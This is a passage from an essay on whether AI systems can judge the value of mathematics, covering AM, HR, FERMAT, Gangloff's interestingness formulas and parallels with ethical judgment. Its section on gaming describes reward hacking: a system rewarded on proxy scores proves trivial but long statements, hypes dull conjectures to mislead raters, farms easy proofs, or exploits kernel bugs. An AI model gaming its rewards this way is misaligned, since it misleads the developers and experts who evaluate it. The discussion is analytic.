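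The best figure for fidelity is the 76 to 91 percent agreement between reviewers of textbook statements translated into Lean. Reviewers may agree less about statements from current research, because the intended meaning of the textbook statements was already settled, at least roughly.

There seem to be no survey data on how far mathematicians agree about the choice of definitions. Discussions among Mathlib's developers show that experts can disagree, but their opinions aren't independent, because they read each other's arguments and have to settle on one decision for the library. Researchers could easily collect independent opinions by comparative judgment, showing mathematicians two equivalent definitions and asking which is better. The question would have to specify a purpose, because a calculus teacher would probably choose the textbook definition of a limit and a Mathlib developer the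 one that uses filters, and both could be right.

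## Can AI systems make these judgments, and how could anyone tell?

People can often check an AI system's judgments of fidelity or novelty by looking for a missing condition or an earlier paper. They have no such check when it judges that a definition is useful or a conjecture is important, though programmers have been writing rules for these judgments since the 1970s.

### AM and its numerical scores

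AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in the mid-1970s, defined new concepts, collected examples of them and proposed conjectures, but it could not prove anything. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes how it worked. AM began with 115 concepts, mostly about finite sets, and about 250 rules of thumb. Each concept had a worth rating on a scale that ran to 1,000; prime numbers, for example, were rated 800. AM also kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalizing it. Any rule that proposed a task had to supply reasons, which together determined the task's numerical rating, and AM always did the highest-rated task next.

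In one run, after AM had defined the divisors of a number, one of its rules led it to look at extreme cases. AM found no numbers with 0 divisors, only the number 1 with 1 divisor, 24 numbers with 2 divisors and 11 with 3. Every number with 3 divisors was a square, like 49, whose divisors are 1, 7 and 49. AM then took the square roots and found that each root had exactly 2 divisors. By its rules this was too unlikely to be a coincidence, so it raised the ratings of the concepts involved. The person watching renamed "numbers with 2 divisors" "primes".

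The pattern has a short proof, though AM had no means of finding the proof. The divisors of n come in pairs, d and n/d, so n can have an odd number of divisors only if some d equals n/d, which makes n equal to d². If n has exactly three divisors, they must be 1, d and d², so d is prime.

According to *Evaluating AM* (1978), a chapter of Lenat's thesis, AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat considered about 130 of them acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have explored them, and about two dozen of those significant. He called the other sixty or seventy "real losers". One of them tested whether two things were equal and inserted the answer, true or false, into a set. AM's worth ratings put the losers far below the winners in all but two cases.

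The agreement between AM's ratings and Lenat's own sorting of the concepts into winners and losers is weaker evidence that the ratings worked than it appears, because Lenat had also written the rules. He compared them to "compiled hindsight" because he had taken them from what mathematicians already did. The agreement shows that AM could reproduce its author's taste in elementary mathematics.

AM's ratings could also lead it to keep reusing the same operation. Compose is the operation of applying one operation after another. Once AM had rated it as interesting, it chose Compose itself as an operation to compose. It then composed the result with itself, producing an operation that needs five other operations as input and has almost no use.

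Sometimes the ratings were better than Lenat's own judgment. AM gave high ratings to numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, 24 and 36. In a passage that this version of the chapter omits, Lenat recalls disliking the time AM spent on them, because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied the same numbers in 1915.

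AM's progress slowed as its concepts became more remote from the ones it had started with. Lenat first blamed its fixed set of rules, since AM could invent concepts but not rules of thumb suited to them. He wrote a successor, Eurisko, that could also invent rules. Lenat and Brown later gave a different explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and small changes to such programs often happen to produce meaningful mathematics. For example, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are too. Without the condition on the first items, the program tests whether the lists have the same length. AM arrived at numbers through a concept of this kind.

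Lenat (1983) noted that John McCarthy had built ties to the foundations of mathematics into Lisp. In other fields, someone had to design a suitable representation for Eurisko. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) draws the lesson that the form of a program's concepts needs to be closely connected to their meaning. If this is right, AM owed much of its success to the space it searched, and its scores for interest deserve less credit.

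### Graffiti and HR

In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and lines). One of its conjectures was that in a connected graph, the average distance between two points is at most the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. Fan Chung proved this in 1988.

Graffiti came to use a filter that kept an inequality only if it held for every graph in the program's collection and, for at least one of them, gave a tighter bound than all the conjectures already kept. This removes redundant conjectures and many false ones. But it does not measure importance, because a conjecture can pass by fitting one odd graph unusually well.

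Around 2000, Simon Colton worked with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh to develop HR, a program named after Hardy and Ramanujan. It built new concepts from old ones and scored them with formulas. One of its concepts was a number divisible by its number of divisors, such as 12, which has six. Mathematicians had already defined these numbers, as with AM's discovery.

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, reimplemented five of HR's formulas. One of them is applicability:

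applicability = examples / (examples + nonexamples)

The program counts only the examples and nonexamples it has found so far. The formula makes some sense, since a concept that almost nothing satisfies may leave little to study. But if the program has checked the numbers from 1 to 100, "n is prime" scores 0.25, because 25 of them are prime, while "n equals n" scores 1, the maximum, because every number equals itself.

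Combining formulas does not necessarily help. Parsimony is 1 divided by the number of arguments a concept takes, and comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build it. Starting from multiplication, rules like HR's can reach the primes in three steps: "d divides n", "the number of divisors of n", and "n has exactly 2 divisors". Starting from equality, one step gives "n equals n". Both concepts take one argument, so they tie on parsimony, but "n equals n" scores higher on comprehensibility.

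| Formula | "n equals n" | "n is prime" |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 1 | 0.25 |
| Parsimony | 1 | 1 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 | 0.33 |
| Total | 3 | 1.58 |

The worthless concept easily beats the primes. A programmer could add a rule against concepts that are always true, but "n is not 7" would satisfy the rule and still beat the primes, because it holds for 99 of the numbers from 1 to 100.

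### Learning a scoring rule

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model search for a better formula instead of writing one by hand. They built an environment called FERMAT, in which a program can define concepts, propose conjectures and send them to an automatic prover. They listed 180 concepts and statements from an introductory number theory book as targets. GPT-4o-mini wrote short programs that score concepts. Each scoring program steered FERMAT through a series of timed runs, and its grade was the average number of targets it reached. The language model then based new programs on the best ones, and repeated this for 64 rounds.

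When FERMAT started with basic arithmetic, random choices reached 4.4 targets in a one-minute run. Comprehensibility, the best of HR's five formulas, reached 8.6, and an equal mixture of all five reached 5.9. Scoring programs that GPT-4o wrote without feedback averaged 6.5, while programs from the two versions of the evolutionary search reached 22.4 and 24.0. In these runs FERMAT went from arithmetic to powers and primes. When it started with only zero, equality and the operation of adding 1, it found addition, multiplication and divisibility.

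Feedback therefore greatly improved the scoring rules, though 24 targets are still only 13 percent of 180. The best programs also overrated equality, which filled FERMAT's theories with redundant or empty statements, as expected from the table. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models, so the totals are weak evidence of what the same method could achieve now. Even with a stronger model, however, the grade would still measure success at finding concepts that a textbook already contains.

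### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, instead learned from the theorems that mathematicians had singled out. These were the main results that Mathlib contributors list at the top of each file, theorems on curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems, and theorems that have names. He then fitted a formula to features of each theorem that can be computed as soon as it is proved, including the length of the proof and the number of subfields it draws on.

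Each test of a formula pairs a theorem that mathematicians singled out with one from the same subfield that they did not, and checks whether the formula ranks the first higher. Guessing would succeed half the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 69 | 67 | 69 |
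| Language model shown the statement | 76 | 81 | 77 |
| Formula using many features | 78 | 83 | 83 |
| Formula and language model together | 81 | 87 | 84 |

Counting how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve these predictions, which is evidence against using dependency graphs as a proxy for importance. The formula gave higher scores to theorems with long proofs relative to their statements, especially when the proofs rested on long chains of earlier results from several subfields. None of these features alone is enough to identify an important theorem. Gangloff points out that some routine calculations are quick to state but slow to prove, whereas Euclid showed in a few lines that the primes never run out.

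The same formula worked almost as well for all three kinds of choice, and giving each subfield its own formula did not improve the predictions. This suggests that much of what mathematicians single out is common across fields, at least as far as these features can express it. But "main result" means main within one file, so a formula that can distinguish a file's central theorem from its lemmas may still be unable to identify which of two files matters more.

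In a harder test, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. A formula picked the original theorem from its group 62 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for guessing. But the formula relied on how predictable each statement was from the text before it in the file, which people had written to lead up to the original theorem. Without this clue, the formula was right 33 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for guessing, and this small advantage did not carry over to new kinds of variant.

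Definitions were harder to judge than theorems. Features available from the start identified the main definition in 61 percent of pairs, and the language model did so in 55 percent, barely better than guessing. Counting later use raised accuracy to 68 percent. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible. The Legendre symbol fits this well, since its value took a long time to become clear. However, his main language model was Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024, so a current model might do much better.

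### Do people and language models find the same problems interesting?

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate how interesting competition problems were, from 0 to 100, and collected ratings from 12 language models. Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 percent of the variation in people's average ratings. Ratings from one half of the human group accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in the other half's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

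This result is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only 18 problems and almost any rater would put one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", near the bottom. The averages also hide two differences between people and models. People's ratings of difficulty accounted for about 47 percent of the variation in their ratings of interest. For the reasoning models the figure was 90 percent or more, so they apparently used "interesting" to mean nearly the same thing as "hard". Most models also gave much the same answer each time, so a single model did not reproduce the range of human opinion, although pooling several models did.

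Models and people agreed much less about problems that language models had written. Mishra and colleagues removed the invalid problems and showed the rest to 30 new participants, who did not know where the problems came from. The participants' ratings averaged about 60 out of 100, so they found many of the problems interesting. But even the model whose ratings came closest to theirs accounted for only about 11 percent of the variation, which could have been chance. An AI system that invents problems and chooses the best ones would need to judge problems like these well.

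The participants did not have to be research mathematicians, so a model could match their tastes perfectly and still be unable to tell which conjectures in algebraic geometry are worth a year's work.

### Systems that propose conjectures and definitions

Several recent systems go beyond rating other people's mathematics. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes a system whose benchmark task was to formulate and relate two definitions of the quantity V − E + F from Euler's formula for polyhedra. One definition counts vertices, edges and faces. The other comes from homology, a branch of topology, and counts the separate pieces of a surface, minus the independent loops that cannot be shrunk to a point, plus the cavities that the surface encloses. This gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a cube's surface and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for the surface of a picture frame, the same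 values as the first definition. The system completed the task, which amounts to rediscovering the idea of homology in a limited setting. This is considerably more sophisticated than AM's route to primes, although people had chosen the goal in advance.

*PatternMiner* (2026) describes an agent that trains small models on mathematical examples and looks at which features they use. In one study, this pointed the agent to the largest parts of certain partitions and led it to inequalities that mathematicians already knew. The agent also searches for examples that a conjecture fails to explain and uses them to refine it, a little like the mathematicians in Lakatos's history. *MECA* (2026) builds its conjectures around mechanisms, roughly ideas about why a conjecture might hold, and discards any conjectures it settles along the way.

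Such systems still need a way to decide which of their conjectures to keep. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) represents known conjectures as points in space and scores each machine-generated conjecture by its position relative to them. The score would favor imitations of existing conjectures if it rewarded closeness, and oddities if it rewarded distance.

Jutla and Sharma (2026) argue in *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* that today's language models can recombine known patterns but can't extend the concepts themselves. Their evidence is mostly historical, such as how vibrating strings and heat flow led mathematicians to Fourier series. It supports the claim that people got important concepts from physics, but it doesn't test what AI systems can do.

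There is currently no standard test of whether AI systems can make these judgments. Abouzaid and colleagues restricted both batches of First Proof to proofs because there was no concrete proposal for one. Gowers wrote in September that language models can now clearly prove interesting theorems without the insights of his Cambridge group, which had studied how people prove such theorems in order to get computers to do the same. But if someone else chose the statement, a system can prove an interesting theorem without recognizing that it is interesting.

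Some evidence about judgment comes from outside pure mathematics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems work that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards for human staff. The leading models averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models struggled to identify the key findings in research and preferred their own output to better work by people.

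An AI judge with that preference would be poor at comparing human and machine-made conjectures, but this may change quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 was one of the leaders at 65 percent in October, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in November. If the two sets of grades are comparable, the score rose 17 points in about three weeks.

### Hiding later mathematics

One possible test is to train a system only on mathematics written before a certain date and ask it for the concepts that came next. For example, the training data could end in 1840, before Kummer introduced ideal numbers, and the test would be whether the system invents something similar.

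It is hard to test a system's judgment without giving away the answer. Asking what to do about the two factorizations of 6 in the numbers a + b√−5 would already direct the system to the right problem. AM's rules also contained hindsight, and Gangloff's formula used a clue from the text around Mathlib's theorems that he had to look for. A system trained only on texts from before 1840 might also fail simply because it had too little training text.

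A recent cutoff date avoids the shortage of text, but it leaves people little time to find out which new concepts matter. Gangloff ran a milder version of the test. He trained a formula on Mathlib's curated lists as they stood at earlier dates and had it rank the theorems that were not yet on them. Theorems that people added within the next two and a half years typically ranked above 87 to 89 percent of the others. The language model did better, but most of the additions were standard theorems that would have appeared in the textbooks it was trained on.

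In predicting which results of a research paper later papers would cite, the formula ranked 57 percent of pairs correctly and the language model 59 percent. Checking whether the authors had stated a result in their introduction, and whether they called it a theorem or something lesser, ranked 63 percent correctly. The authors had a large advantage because they knew what their paper was about.

Mathematics could also have developed well along other paths. If Lenat had graded AM by whether it found what he expected, he would have marked its concept of numbers with many divisors as a mistake. Similarly, a system that proposed a better concept than the one people adopted would fail a test based on history.

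### Asking experts without telling them the source

Experts could instead compare conjectures from people and AI systems without knowing which are which. First Proof shows that blind assessment is practical for proofs. The organizers gave the AI systems' 39 solutions random animal names, and 30 experts refereed them, at least two per solution. However, the organizers told the referees to give correctness the most weight, and experts can usually agree on correctness once somebody points out an error. A ranking of conjectures by importance would depend more on who the experts were.

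Hiding the source of each problem may not work either. When Mishra and colleagues used software to map problems by meaning, those written by people and those written by language models formed separate clusters. Experts who noticed the difference could favor the kind they preferred.

Comparing the conjectures would also take a lot of experts' time. If a system produces 1,000 conjectures and each appears in ten comparisons, experts would have to make 5,000 comparisons, since each involves two conjectures. At five minutes each, which is long enough only for a first impression, these would take about 417 hours. If the developers instead pick ten conjectures to submit, the test partly measures the developers' taste, so the system should have to make that selection itself.

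### Waiting to see what people use

Lenat suggested in a footnote that one could judge AM by waiting to see how many future articles referred to it, "and in what light". One could judge AI-made concepts the same way, without needing experts to agree on what makes a concept good. Gangloff's results suggest that later use is especially informative for definitions.

The drawback is the wait, which was about four decades for Leavitt's algebras. A faster version would be to ask AI systems and human experts to predict which new definitions people will use in five years, and to publish the predictions in advance. This would compare their judgment fairly, but only on definitions that catch on within those five years.

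Use is also a poor measure when the system itself uses the concepts. HR scores a concept's productivity as the fraction of all concepts whose construction includes it. If a program composes an operation with itself, builds another operation from the result, and continues until it has a chain of 100 concepts, the first appears in the construction of the other 99. It therefore scores 0.99 if the program has no other concepts. AM's runaway use of Compose would have looked highly productive by this measure. One could count only use by people, but that becomes harder to separate from use by AI systems as they write more of the proofs.

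### Why these scores invite gaming

Developers often train an AI system by rewarding it for a high score. If the score is only a proxy for what people want, the system will tend to learn to exploit cases where the two differ. A system rewarded according to Gangloff's formula could learn to prove what the millionth digit of π is, since the statement is short and the proof is long. A system rewarded according to a language model's ratings could learn to describe dull conjectures in exciting words, which can mislead human raters too.

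This problem arises even without training, because searching many conjectures for high scores also finds the judge's mistakes. Suppose one conjecture in 1,000 is good, and a judge recognizes every good one but also praises 1 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 conjectures, the judge would praise all 100 good ones and 999 others. About 91 percent of the praised conjectures would not be good, even though the judge was right in about 99 percent of cases.

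Kernel-checked proofs of fixed statements are much safer to reward. Even an ugly proof establishes the statement. To get the reward without proving the statement, a system would have to exploit a bug in the kernel or add an axiom, which `#print axioms` exposes. It could also exploit a mistake in the formal statement, as Loeffler and Stoll feared, so people have to check each statement, but only once, and they can do it before training starts.

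This protection works only if someone other than the system chooses the statements. If the system can choose them, it can collect rewards forever by proving that 17 + 18 = 35, that 17 + 19 = 36, and so on. Its developers then need a score for which statements are worth proving, and that score is again a proxy. They can make gaming harder by combining several judges or keeping some out of training, although judges that are language models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes. They can also keep comparing the scores with new expert opinions, which takes more of the experts' time as the system produces more mathematics.

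## How closely do these judgments resemble ethical ones?

Developers keep needing new expert opinions because nobody has found a formula for a good definition or an important theorem, just as nobody has found an agreed formula for right action. Srivastava calls the choice of what to ask, what to define and what to regard as important "a judgment of value". But people also make value judgments about wines, tools and chess openings, usually without considering ethics, so connecting mathematical judgment with ethics takes more argument.

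The claim is that choosing definitions, weighing significance and assessing understanding are closer to ethical judgment than to checking a proof. It concerns how people reach and defend these judgments, and does not imply that a poor definition is immoral. Because the claim is comparative, the resemblance to ethics need not be strong. Checking a proof is an extreme case, since the rules are fixed in advance, any two correct kernels give the same result, and nobody's aims affect it.

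### Questions without an agreed procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He calls research conceptual when people have to evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing, because neither experiments nor formal methods help much. Philosophy is one of his main examples. He counts mathematics as normal science because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established, but he is thinking of questions such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct. By his definition, whether a theorem matters is a conceptual question, like those in philosophy.

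Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, classify questions instead of fields. They call a question conceptual if people have no accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but can still make progress by debating arguments. Under this definition, whether a formalization faithfully represents an intuitive concept is a conceptual question, but whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is not.

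Unlike proof checking, these judgments have no procedure, but that doesn't make them similar to ethical judgments. Historians have no agreed procedure for deciding what caused a war, and that isn't an ethical question.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Someone who calls an act cruel both describes it as causing suffering and condemns it. In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick". Mathematicians use "deep", "natural", "trivial" and "ad hoc" in a similar way. A mathematician who calls a definition ad hoc means that its author made it up to handle particular cases and that this is a fault.

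If "deep" were a neutral description with approval added, someone who cared nothing for mathematics could learn the description and apply it to new theorems. John McDowell argued in 1981 that it may be impossible to separate description from evaluation in this way for moral words. The acts that a community calls cruel might have nothing in common that an outsider could recognize without at least imagining what the community cares about.

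Gangloff's formula is a partial test of McDowell's idea for mathematics. It usually identified the theorems that mathematicians had singled out, so an outsider can match many of their judgments using a neutral description. But Gangloff had to fit the formula to mathematicians' own choices, and it can still give a high score to a long, dull calculation that no mathematician would call deep.

Thick words are also common outside ethics. People call a chess move clumsy or bread stale. Mathematicians' vocabulary shows that they are evaluating something, but not that the evaluation is like a moral one.

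### Adjusting principles and cases to each other

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that people justify a rule of logic by showing that it agrees with the particular inferences they accept, and justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's general principles and particular judgments fit together. He started from "considered judgments", which people make calmly and without a personal stake in the outcome.

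*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives a similar description. Philosophers give intuitions about cases real but limited weight, and they also care whether principles are simple and appealing in themselves. Two people who follow the method carefully can still reach different conclusions.

The definition of "same size" for infinite collections shows the method at work in mathematics. Two principles seem obvious:

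- *Pairing.* Two collections have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over.
- *Part and whole.* A collection is larger than any part of it that leaves something out.

Both principles hold for finite collections, but they conflict for the whole numbers. Every whole number n can be paired with the even number 2n, so by the pairing principle there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. By the other principle there are fewer even numbers, because they leave out 1, 3, 5 and so on.

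Galileo noticed a conflict of this kind in 1638, using square numbers, and concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities. He kept both principles by restricting them to finite collections. In the 1870s Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle for all collections and gave up the other.

Cantor could have chosen differently. In 2003 Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso published a theory of infinite sizes that keeps the principle that the whole is larger than the part. In their theory, though, sliding a collection one step along the number line can change its size, even though every member still has a partner. Adding 1 to every member of the collection 1, 2, 3, … gives 2, 3, 4, …, which is only part of the original collection and must therefore be smaller. Anyone choosing between the theories has to decide which consequence is harder to accept.

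The moral principle that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small benefit fits most people's judgments about bullying and cruelty to pets. But many people who accept it also think it is fine to eat pork from factory farms. If the pigs suffer seriously and the pleasure of eating them is a small benefit, these people have to revise either the principle or their judgment about pork.

Someone whose moral principle conflicts with eating pork could restrict the principle to human beings, as Galileo restricted his principles to finite collections. A critic will ask why species should matter. If they answer that only beings who can reason count, the principle no longer protects infants, and almost everyone is more confident that infants deserve protection than that eating pork is acceptable. They could also keep the principle as it is and stop eating pork. Carlsmith mentions eating meat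 as something a person might come to reject in this way. He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to medical experiments on pigs.

The two cases have the same structure. This is good evidence that choosing a definition is unlike checking a proof, because nobody changes the rules of a proof assistant after disliking one of its theorems. Lean's developers did fix the kernel in July, but they were correcting a program that had failed to follow its rules. The shared structure is weaker evidence that choosing a definition especially resembles ethics, because Rawls borrowed the method from Goodman, who was writing about logic.

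### Where ethics is different

Cantor's definition gained support from theorems. In 1874 he proved that the real numbers cannot be paired with the whole numbers, so there is more than one infinite size. He also showed that the whole numbers can be paired with the algebraic numbers, which are those that solve a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. It follows that most real numbers are not algebraic. Joseph Liouville had proved only in 1844 that non-algebraic numbers exist at all. People who disliked Cantor's definition could still check these proofs.

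Moral principles can also gain support over time. Jeremy Bentham argued in the 1780s that the suffering of animals matters, and many more people agree with him now. But counting this as evidence for his principle requires believing that the change was an improvement, which is itself a moral judgment. Mathematics differs only in degree, since mathematicians also have to judge that Cantor's theorems are worth having. Leopold Kronecker, for example, opposed the work, though he was one of Cantor's former teachers.

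Mathematicians also share more of their aims than people in ethical disputes do. The Fields medallists' declaration, which Tao published, describes mathematicians as varied in approach but "joined by core values". Gowers refused to sign because he disagreed about one of those values, but he and the signatories all want both solutions and understanding. People who disagree about abortion or punishment often share no comparable goal.

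However, mathematicians do not agree more than philosophers about everything. Carlsmith observes that philosophers often agree about which work is excellent even when they disagree about the answers. Mathematicians, by contrast, agree about which theorems are true but gave the same proof very different ratings in surveys. Cooper and colleagues relied on the kind of agreement Carlsmith describes when they had people rate 951 critiques of arguments, on the theory that an argument is easier to judge than its conclusion. Four raters, who did not have to agree on the best voting system, gave one critique of an argument for approval voting overall scores of 0.27, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35 out of 1. This is a single, selected example, and raters who disagreed strongly could discuss the critique and add a revised rating.

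The largest difference is that people can disregard judgments of mathematical importance without doing anything wrong. Suppose a retired teacher fills notebooks with theorems about constant functions for fun. Mathematicians can call the theorems unimportant, but they have no grounds for complaint if the teacher continues. If the teacher enjoyed tormenting cats, nobody would accept "I don't care about cats" as an excuse. Immanuel Kant called moral requirements categorical because they apply to people regardless of what they want.

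Philippa Foot argued in 1972 that the rules of etiquette also apply to people who do not care about them. Ignoring a handshake is rude even if one despises manners. So a rule's applying to everyone does not show that everyone has a reason to obey it. If she was right, morality has less special authority than Kant thought and is closer to mathematics, where a definition can be bad by mathematical standards even if its author likes it. But most people expect moral standards to outweigh other considerations, which nobody expects of standards for definitions.

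### Is taste or practical judgment a better comparison?

Mathematicians often talk about taste, and philosophers have long asked whether taste can be right or wrong. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume argued that the standard is the joint verdict of good judges, who have sharp perception, long practice, wide experience for comparison and no prejudice. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men try wine from a barrel. One tastes leather and the other iron, and everyone laughs at both. The empty barrel turns out to contain an old key on a leather strap, which explains both tastes.

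In Hume's essay on taste, two men detect leather and iron in a wine, and turn out to be right when a key on a leather thong is found in the barrel. The history of the Legendre symbol is rather similar. A mathematician in 1800 who sensed that the symbol was natural could not have proved it, but Artin's reciprocity law later confirmed that judgment. Hume also allowed for differences in taste that are nobody's fault, such as preferring Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. Gowers's spectrum between people who love problems and people who love theories fits this second category well.

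Kant argued in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that a person who calls something beautiful expects everyone to agree but cannot prove it from rules, because the judgment rests on a feeling of pleasure. This may be true when mathematicians call a proof beautiful, but it is a poor description of how they judge importance. Calegari's students can learn that a theorem matters because many others depend on it, even if they take no pleasure in it. A mathematician who learns of an unexpected application also has a reason to revise an earlier opinion of a theorem's importance.

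These judgments can also be compared with practical judgments about how to achieve a given end. An engineer can choose steel over aluminum for a bridge based on the load it must carry and what it can cost, without making any moral or aesthetic judgment. Many choices of definition are like this, including number theorists' definition of "prime" and Mathlib's use of filters to define limits.

This comparison works as long as the aim is clear. The philosopher David Wiggins pointed out in the 1970s that people often start with a vague aim, such as an interesting holiday, and that the hard part is deciding what would count as one. A mathematician who wants to understand the zeros of the zeta function must likewise decide what would count as understanding them. Wiggins was writing about practical reasoning in general, including how to live, so judgment about means starts to look like ethics when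 the aim is vague in this way.

The comparisons suggest a different verdict for each kind of judgment:

| Judgment | What can settle it | Closest comparison | Like ethics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The author's intention, test lemmas | Interpreting a contract | Slightly |
| Best definition for a fixed aim | Proofs, trial use | Choosing a tool | Slightly |
| Best definition when the aim is open | Argument, later theorems | Deciding what to aim for | Fairly closely |
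| Significance | Argument, later use | Ethics, with some taste | Most closely |
| Novelty of a statement | An earlier paper | Searching an archive | Hardly at all |
| Novelty of a method | Specialists' comparison of proofs | Expert appraisal | Somewhat |
| Whether a person understands | What the person can do | Examining a student | Slightly |
| How much understanding is worth | Argument | Ethics | Closely |

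Judgments of novelty resemble ethical ones least when "novel" means only that nobody has published the statement before. A remark in a 1981 paper settled whether the solution to Erdős Problem 1089 was new, regardless of anyone's values. Understanding raises both a factual question and a question of value. Avigad's account makes it possible to test whether someone understands a proof, but no test can establish whether that understanding is worth more than another solved problem, which is what Gowers and the medallists disagree about.

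### Arrow's theorem

One theorem belongs to mathematics and ethics at once. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Voters rank three or more candidates, and the rule combines their rankings into a single ranking for the group. Arrow's conditions, in their usual modern form, are as follows:

- *Any rankings.* The rule must work however the voters rank the candidates.
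- *Unanimity.* If every voter puts A above B, so does the group.
- *Independence.* The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A and B, and not on where anyone puts C.
- *No dictator.* No voter's preferences always prevail.

The proof is short when there are two voters, Ann and Ben, and three candidates, and voters may not rank candidates as tied. Consider the cases where Ann prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A. By independence, the group's ranking of A and B must be the same in all of them. Suppose the group ranks A above B.

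Suppose Ann ranks the candidates A, B, C and Ben ranks them B, C, A. The group puts A above B by assumption, and B above C because both voters do. So it must put A above C, although Ben prefers C to A. By independence, the group puts A above C whenever Ann prefers A to C and Ben does not.

Now let Ann rank them C, A, B, while Ben's ranking stays the same. Both prefer C to A, and the group still puts A above B, so it must put C above B. Ann therefore also gets her way when she prefers C to B and Ben does not. Repeating these two arguments with the letters exchanged covers every pair of candidates, which makes Ann a dictator.

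If the group had put B above A at the start, Ben would be the dictator by the same reasoning. The group cannot rank A and B as tied, because by the first argument it would still put A above C. Ann would then be a dictator, and the group would have to put A above B, contradicting the tie. With more voters, a similar but longer argument narrows the set of people who always get their way to one.

Tobias Nipkow has formalized Arrow's theorem in Isabelle, and Freek Wiedijk in Mizar. A proof assistant can therefore certify that Arrow's conditions conflict, but it cannot help anyone decide which one to give up.

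One could give up independence, for example. Suppose each voter gives 2 points to their favorite, 1 to the next candidate and 0 to the last. If Ann ranks the candidates A, B, C and Ben ranks them B, A, C, then A and B both get 3 points. If Ben moves A to the bottom, making his ranking B, C, A, then B wins by 3 points to 2. Neither voter has changed their mind about which of A and B is better, so this rule violates independence. A defender could say that the result should change, because putting C between B and A suggests that Ben strongly prefers B. A critic could reply that the rule lets Ben help B win by pretending to like C.

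One could instead drop the requirement that the rule work for any rankings. If every voter has a favorite point on a left-to-right line and prefers candidates closer to it, majority voting gives a consistent ranking for any odd number of voters. But then someone has to decide what to do when voters disagree about more than one issue.

Cooper and colleagues use voting to illustrate their distinction. The question of what properties a voting rule should have is conceptual, unlike the question of whether a set of voting axioms is inconsistent. The choice between the pairing principle and the principle of part and whole is similar, because a proof can show that they conflict without showing which to keep. The main difference is that people who prefer Benci and Di Nasso's theory of size can use it without affecting anyone else, whereas an electorate has to share one voting rule.

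### A different debate about morality and mathematics

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane also compares the two subjects in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), but he asks whether moral and mathematical claims are true independently of what people think, and how anyone could know. Many philosophers believe in mathematical facts but doubt that there are moral ones. Clarke-Doane argues that the usual reasons for treating them differently fail. Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms that they cannot prove, and he thinks these axioms are no more self-evident than basic moral beliefs.

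Clarke-Doane does find a difference between mathematics and morality. Euclid's geometry has exactly one parallel to a given line through a point outside it, and hyperbolic geometry has many. As pure mathematics, neither is mistaken, because each is true of its own kind of space. He thinks much of mathematics may be like this. If morality were like this too, an act could be right by one standard and wrong by another, with both standards equally true, but a person would still have to decide whether to do it.

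His argument is about truth and axioms, while the claim about mathematical judgment is about worth. Someone could believe that every mathematical statement is objectively true or false and still think that significance depends on human aims, or doubt that numbers exist and still think that some theorems about them are plainly more important than others. But the two debates overlap in his example, because mathematicians who accept both geometries still have to decide which one to study or use. He says that this kind of practical question remains in ethics too.

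### Does success in mathematics carry over to moral philosophy?

AI systems can now prove famous theorems, and some people hope that similar systems will make progress on moral questions, where nobody can check the answers. In one route Carlsmith describes, developers would train AI systems on tasks with clear measures of success until the systems acquired general abilities that carried over to other tasks. He warns that this might require much more powerful systems, which would be more dangerous. The question matters to him for a practical reason, since he wants AI systems to help with AI safety research, part of which is conceptual. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI systems given such work could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone.

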